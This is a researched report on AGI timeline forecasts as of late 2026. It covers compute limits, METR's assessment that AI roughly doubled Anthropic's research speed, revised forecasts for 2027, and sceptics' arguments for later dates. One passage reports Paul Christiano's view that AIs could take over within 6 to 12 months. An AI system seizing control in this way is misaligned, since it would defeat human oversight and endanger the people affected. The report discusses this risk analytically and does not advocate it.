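Ord's reason is that much of companies' recent progress has come from two sources that will soon give less. One is reinforcement learning, which at first used little computation. He estimated that companies could expand it about tenfold before it used as much computation as pretraining, and about tenfold again after that. The other is letting models think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. Ord warned that benchmarks that ignore cost might not show this rising expense. He also thinks reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that companies can check automatically, so benchmarks overstate progress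 on everything else.

More pretraining won't easily make up the difference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Compute would take about ten years to grow that much at fourfold a year, and about 41 years at Nesov's 1.4-fold. But small reductions in error have brought large gains in ability before, so these figures don't translate directly into a date for AGI.

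If Ord is right, the yearly chance of AGI may peak in 2026 or 2027. He acknowledges that researchers may find something new to scale up, as they did with reinforcement learning. Most of the years his forecast covers are also still in the future.

### What could keep progress going?

Better algorithms might make up for some of the missing compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3 each year and hardware progress by about 1.4. Together, they would still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years if AI investment stayed at a constant share of GDP. But Todd argues that algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies froze both compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to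 half its speed. They also expected that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not visibly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032. If so, the yearly chance of AGI could peak after 2030.

AI that does its own research could remove the shortage of researchers, but it would still need chips and electricity.

Investment could also continue past the predicted limits. According to Epoch AI, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. The Information now cites a McKinsey projection of data-centre demand that would require nearly that much investment by 2030. That investment may not happen, but people who dismissed such sums as absurd in 2024 were too quick to do so.

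Even if growth in computing power slows, AGI could still arrive afterwards. Another commenter on Nesov's post estimated the later growth at about 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, because factories would keep expanding and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. If the yearly chance of AGI in the invented forecast falls by only one percentage point a year, from 10% in 2030 to 6% in 2034, the median moves from the end of 2037 to 2034, and 2029 is still the most likely year.

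### Which forecasts have this shape?

A forecast's percentiles show whether the yearly chance it implies falls over time. The table gives the average yearly chance implied by some of the forecasts from earlier sections. These forecasts are about different milestones, so only the change from the earlier period to the later one can be compared between them.

| Forecast | Earlier period | Later period |
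|---|---|---|
| FRI experts, AGI | 2% (to 2039) | 3% (2039–2050) |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | 9% (to October 2028) | 6% (June 2033 to June 2045) |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | 25% (January 2027 to January 2029) | 7% (to January 2050) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | 20% (June 2027 to January 2030) | 4% (to October 2070) |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | About 50% (January to November 2027) | About 50% (to April 2030) |

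Halstead's and Lifland's yearly probabilities fall steeply, and the Metaculus crowd's fall gently. The FRI experts' rise slightly, so as a group they don't seem to think AGI is likelier before 2030 than just after. Kokotajlo thinks the Automated Coder is so unlikely to arrive after April 2030 that a slowdown would hardly affect his median.

A forecaster's yearly chance of AGI can fall over time even if they aren't thinking about compute. Someone who is unsure whether today's methods can produce AGI will lower the chance, since each year without AGI is evidence that those methods can't.

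The argument could therefore explain much of why some forecasters' most likely years fall between 2028 and 2030, but very little of why anyone's median does. A forecaster with a median in those years needs separate evidence that AGI will probably arrive before the limits take effect. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based forecasting models have central estimates in the 2030s, which is consistent with an early peak and a later median. Years before the 2024 analysis, some forecasters, including Legg and Kokotajlo, had already chosen dates near 2030. The approaching limits are also not among the recorded reasons for revising a date.

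If the early 2030s pass without AGI, forecasters who do rely on this argument should push their dates back much further than those who extrapolate a capability trend, who might add a year or two. At the end of 2032, the forecaster in the invented example would see a 3% chance of AGI in each following year, which puts the new median 23 years away.

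## Why did several forecasters move to 2027 in November 2026?

Several forecasters moved to 2027 because METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research much more than the forecasters had expected at this stage. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

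METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on records and interviews.

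Anthropic reaches one of its safety thresholds when its models improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR also read a private version of that risk report and, according to Brinsa, calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted text.)

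Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The evidence for a doubling

The main evidence METR could publish is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously had in about two.

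The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

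Much of the case depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7x in its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

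METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or an examiner can easily grade. Infobae notes that METR may have overestimated the speed-up for that reason, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated it if automating more research tasks is about to speed up progress further.

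### How much of it is AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted.

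The 80% attributed to AI matters more to a forecast than the doubling does. If Anthropic sped up because its models help researchers, better models should speed it up again, whereas the effect of good hiring or one big discovery will probably fade. But outsiders have very little evidence for the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, and according to Brinsa, the company's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

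METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion. The assessment also didn't cover the period from about 2028, when limits on chips, power and money could start to slow progress.

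### A twelvefold speed-up for staff

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that they had given half that figure a few months earlier for a previous model, Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered by clicking an emoji, with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey. It found that the survey provided little information about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. In a separate survey about AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

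The twelvefold and twofold figures could still both be right. Cotra argues that doubling a company's overall progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' speed, and works out how much more in three steps.

Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. Compute is growing no faster than before, so faster algorithmic progress has to account for all of the speed-up. If algorithms used to supply half the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (0.5 from compute plus 1.5 from algorithms makes 2). If they used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

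Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. This happens sooner when research moves faster, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they would need a speed-up of about 10x.

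That is close to the staff's 12x, but she calls her figure very uncertain, and the second step alone can change it a lot. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, tripling the pace would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9. The staff's answers are compatible with METR's estimate, but the polls could still be a poor measurement.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

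The AI Futures Project used METR's findings to estimate how much AI speeds up overall progress, a quantity its own model predicts. Lifland and colleagues put the speedup at 1.7x. Roughly, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9, which adds about 0.7 to a baseline of 1.

That was very unlikely under their model. In August, less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. The team calculates that AI research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo had spent much of the previous year describing as too fast.

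Barring a deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters on the team now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their stand-in for AGI, will arrive before 2028. They say METR's assessment was the biggest of many influences, and they support the new dates with several calculations.

| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
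| Research taste | AIs keep getting better at choosing experiments at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of ECI | Each further point of ECI speeds up software research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
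| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI can keep accelerating its own software research without a faster supply of chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The model's runs that match a 1.7x speed-up are the realistic ones | February 2027 |

Two of the methods give two dates each. The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the team allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The ECI-based method gives December if staff reports of past speed-ups are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in twelve months.

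Only the labour uplift method gives a date outside 2027. Its authors think that date may be too late, since growth could be faster than exponential and the method ignores the effect of automation on later progress. But they concede that staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

The filtered model is based on many runs of the AI Futures Model, each with different values for its uncertain inputs. The team kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November 2026 and looked at when SAR arrived in them. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 4% of runs would have reached 1.7x in time. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is why SAR follows so soon.

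When the team also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, SAR arrived later. Runs that reach 1.7x by November usually grow faster than a rise from 1.2x would imply, so the extra condition removes some of the fastest-growing ones.

February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The filter treats 1.7x as known, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3x. It also keeps the model's structure, even though the model failed to predict the result it is now being matched to. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors. Their main claim, that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, doesn't depend on the February date, since most of the simple methods also give dates in 2027.

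Lifland's own median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

### Greenblatt, Christiano and Davidson

Ryan Greenblatt, whose more cautious views had helped lengthen Kokotajlo's estimates in August, also changed his mind. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Rodriguez reports that he now says he was seriously wrong, and calls the assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

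Researchers in this circle had already discussed what would change their minds. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a 4x productivity uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded that all their work was very unlikely to have really sped up fourfold, but that the writer's timeline would be radically shorter if the writer believed it had. Cotra calculates that METR's assessment implies a speedup of at least fourfold.

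Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks about the situation and then an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi counts both men among those who revised their views. According to Zvi, Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This warning about takeover risk doesn't give a median date for AGI.

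Cotra calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but she hasn't given a probability for this.

Tom Davidson, whose simple model appears in the table, was less persuaded than the AI Futures Project. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two claims that other reactions tended to treat as one. He updated strongly towards the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

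Progress can keep accelerating without a faster supply of chips only if more capable models supply much more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the recent evidence for the first condition is strong. The evidence also counts against economists who thought a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel out almost any gain in labour, because the company has become about twice as fast without its compute growing any faster. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may only work at a larger scale of training. He considers an "intelligence explosion" far from inevitable. SAR in 2027 requires only the first condition, while TED-AI before 2028 also requires fast progress after SAR.

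### Was it news?

Zvi complained that people should have moved months earlier. He changed his own forecast only slightly, because the companies had been describing the acceleration in public. He pointed out that about six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x. Anthropic had also published a graph of how much of its research its models were doing. Benjamin Todd extrapolated that graph and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

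An even earlier public clue was Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

Two things were new, although Zvi is right that much of this was already available. First, the earlier estimates had come from a company preparing to sell shares, so a sceptic could reasonably discount them, but METR had seen the internal data and had no stake in the sale. Second, the scores of the latest unreleased models were new, and they changed the shape of the trend. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

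Forecasters who already trusted Anthropic's statements therefore had little reason to move in November compared with those who had discounted them. This may partly explain why Zvi's dates changed so little and Greenblatt's view changed so much.

### What outsiders can and can't check

Anyone can fit different lines to METR's chart. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord did something similar and got a lower estimate, with progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. He allowed for a one-off jump in ability, which larger training runs tend to produce, because Mythos came from a much larger run than earlier models.

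dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post by a user of the forum LessWrong, tested the same idea with several versions of the chart. A jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, 1.63 times the earlier slope, fitted the scores well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. The user's best guess was that METR's doubling is correct for the autumn, but that progress for much of 2026 was only about 1.5 times the old rate.

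The last column of the next table applies METR's 80% to each estimate. This is only an illustration, because METR reached that figure from its own reading of the evidence.

| Reading of the AECI scores | Speed-up in progress | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1x to 2.9x | 1.1x to 2.5x |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.3x |
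| Anthropic, for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| Ord, with a jump at Mythos | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.6x to 1.7x | 1.5x to 1.6x |

On Ord's reading, AI's contribution is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected before the assessment, so the AECI scores alone would have given Greenblatt little reason to change his mind.

Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of the evidence METR was allowed to show, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. If that evidence is as strong as METR thinks, Ord's correction matters less, but outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

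The comparison with other companies is easier to test. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine why Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with its competitors' models. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for the 80%, its analysis of bottlenecks, or its data on training compute. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let outsiders debate the evidence properly, but might therefore not settle the question. METR published a follow-up on public models on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also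 getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stood against its safety threshold.

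METR had been blunter about Anthropic's August statement, saying that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

In the week of METR's assessment, Cotra writes, Anthropic told investors in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In a later filing, Rodriguez reports, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

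## Why do other experts expect AGI later?

Most experts who expect AGI later accept that AI is improving quickly. They object to the measures behind the early forecasts, the method companies are using, or the milestone itself. More data could settle some of these disagreements, but not all.

| Argument for later dates | What it disputes | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks | The present level and the growth rate | Several years of success rates on companies' own tasks |
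| Success half the time is too low a bar | The threshold | Measurements at 95% or 99% success |
| AI can't learn on the job, remember well or judge ideas | The threshold | Tests lasting months, though they can't show how long a fix will take |
| Language models are a dead end | Whether the growth can continue as far as AGI | Very little before progress stops or AGI arrives |
| Adoption and physical work will take longer | The definition | Nothing, since forecasters have to choose a milestone |

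### How much worse is AI at real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and that agents at Google do so on tasks that would take about nine minutes. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

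OpenAI's data cover requests that its researchers made during their work. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and left out unclear cases (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that between March and October agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

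METR's formula converts these percentages into rough time horizons. The illustrative calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The table supports him at 80% success but not at 50%, where growth was nearly as fast as METR's four-month doubling. Agents got much better at long tasks that they still often fail, while the length of task that a researcher could safely leave to them barely changed. The 80% row is the shakier one, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. (Its match with Naam's 16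 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.)

OpenAI's benchmark scores imply a very different growth rate. The company's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points of ECI, so the horizon should be doubling about every 3.7 months.

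The 33-fold gap in level matters less than it first appears to, because about five doublings would close it, and those take 20 months at four months each. Naam accepts that exponential growth would quickly close such a gap, so his case for much later dates depends on slower growth. Some of the gap may also come from how METR times people. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to an expert's times, the gap may be only about threefold.

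The growth rate is harder to dismiss, but OpenAI's data isn't yet enough to establish it. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The true improvement is smaller than the figures suggest if researchers have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, and larger if they have started handing over harder tasks of the same length.

Agents can also speed up research without finishing tasks alone. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Yet Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

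Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. That is closer to Naam's view than to METR's finding at Anthropic. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

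### Tasks that are hard to check

One explanation for the gap is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working with other agents, for instance, and few penalise a single mistake heavily.

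The choice of tasks could bias the growth rate as well as the level, if Toby Ord is right that reinforcement learning mostly helps with tasks a computer can check.

METR has begun to test other kinds of tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

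An earlier METR experiment used a real research contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the March 2026 record. Each 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. AI was better value than people only on budgets of up to $3,300, and some models were not better value at any budget. But the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so models are improving at this kind of work too.

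OpenAI's results don't simply show agents doing well at checkable work and badly at work that needs judgement. Its agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models, even though a computer can test code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists a 69% success rate for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or OpenAI's classifier may pass a well-written message more readily than a working system.

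### Is success half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argued in May 2026 that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data on success rates of 95% or 99%. The 80% time horizons support his first point. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

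The table extends METR's curve to higher success rates. The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR considers even the 16-hour figure unreliable.

| Success rate | Opus 4.5, the leader in January 2026 | Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | At least 16 hours |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | About 4 minutes |

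If these extrapolations are roughly right, a model that can do two days' work half the time is almost completely reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes. That would be a serious problem for a system working without supervision. But the time horizons for higher success rates have grown faster than the 50% horizon, so on METR's tasks reliability seems to be catching up, although at OpenAI it seems to be falling further behind.

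Requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date by a limited amount. For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is about 230 times the 99% horizon, a difference of nearly eight doublings. At four months per doubling, that adds a little over two and a half years.

### What the models still can't do

Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, but he describes gaps that a sceptic could also cite. Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning. Models don't automatically learn from new information, they lose track of information during long tasks, and they can solve a hard maths problem and then make a basic logical mistake. Hassabis thinks researchers will have to fix all of these problems before AGI arrives.

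In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away and also named continual learning as a gap. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and thinks it shows how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product. He said that self-driving cars are still far from finished, and that those with no one at the wheel rely on remote staff whom passengers never see.

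The 2026 models have narrowed some of these gaps. Reliability has improved on METR's tasks, as the table shows. There is less sign of progress on continual learning, which the main benchmarks hardly measure because each task starts afresh. Companies may be able to work around the lack of continual learning. OpenAI reports that its agents troubleshoot its research systems so well that fewer people attend its teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them. An agent that looks up how the company works each time could do many of the same jobs as one that remembers, at least where most of the work is text and code.

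People still supply nearly all the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people came up with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them believed he was still better than AI at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

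Experts can agree on which abilities AI still lacks and disagree about when AGI will arrive. Hassabis and Karpathy name some of the same problems, but Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years, while Karpathy expected it to take ten. They mainly disagree about how quickly researchers will solve those problems, which benchmark scores can't show in advance.

### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors that build up. A language model writes a token (a word or part of one) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is:

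(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% at 1,000 tokens and under 1% at 5,000.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a model can't recover from its errors. Coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again. According to Lee, METR's 50% time horizon was four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would be hard to explain if errors always built up this way.

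LeCun's other argument is harder to test. He says that people and animals learn how the world works by watching and acting in it, and that text contains too little of this knowledge. He wants to build systems that learn to predict the effects of actions. Many researchers share his doubts about the current approach. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reported in April 2026 that a growing number of AI researchers see language models as a dead end.

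Steady progress can't refute the claim that language models are a dead end, because a method that will eventually fail may improve steadily until it does. But even if the claim is true, AGI might not come late. Companies are already combining language models with other techniques. Marcus himself attributes part of Mythos Preview's success in coding and maths to formal verification, a symbolic technique outside the language model. Such combinations could produce AGI early even if language models alone aren't enough. Language models may also only need to become good enough at AI research to help find whatever replaces them, which is why the AI Futures Project focuses on automating research first.

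### Adoption, physical work and slower growth

Businesses may take years to use what AI can already do. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argued that Mythos Preview's record on METR's tasks wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Robots also lag behind software. These are good reasons to expect full automation of labour, which includes physical jobs, to come late, but they don't count against an early date for TED-AI, because it doesn't require robots or businesses to adopt it.

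The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) excludes physical work from its definition of AGI, although it requires a commercial product at a limited price. The median expert on its panel still expects AGI around mid-century. The panel's other answers suggest that its members expect slower growth. According to FRI, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened. If it doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. The median expert gave a 50% chance of that happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' date implies a doubling time of a year and a half to two years.

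It is reasonable to expect slower growth, and some people who forecast early AGI expect it too. *METR Time Horizons* calculated in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Kokotajlo predicted in December 2025 that the boost from reinforcement learning would fade. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted this, by 2027, but still gave a median of about three years to AGI.

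Although the panel's experts forecast late dates for AGI, on average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity. Many of them must therefore expect AI to transform society before any system can beat top professionals in every desk job.

Some disagreements about capability growth may remain however much benchmark data we collect. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A small rise in score can be a large gain in useful ability, or the reverse. Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in hours, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from one month to two.

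### Why many forecasters moved later in 2025

A METR trial published in July 2025 provided that year's most striking evidence for later AGI dates. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

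AI was also falling behind the *AI 2027* scenario on benchmarks. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5, released in August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, only five minutes longer than the previous record. One reader replied that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve required four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would reach that. None did, and Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. Another reader pointed out that the scenario had AI solving 85% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%.

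These results were good reasons to abandon the scenario's schedule, but weaker reasons to expect AGI much later. Even before the results came in, the scenario's lead author thought 2028 was a better median than 2027. METR's trial measured the slowdown with early-2025 tools, used by people who already knew their projects well and so needed less help.

METR's later work weakly suggests the opposite. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* reports that in February 2026 METR said developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than a year earlier, but that selection effects made its new data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. A month later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

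The 2025 trial is now a poor guide to how much AI helps, but it is still relevant to the 2026 forecasts. The developers in the trial believed they were faster with AI when they were slower, and some of the new 2027 dates rely on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed.

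## How well have forecasters predicted recent AI progress?

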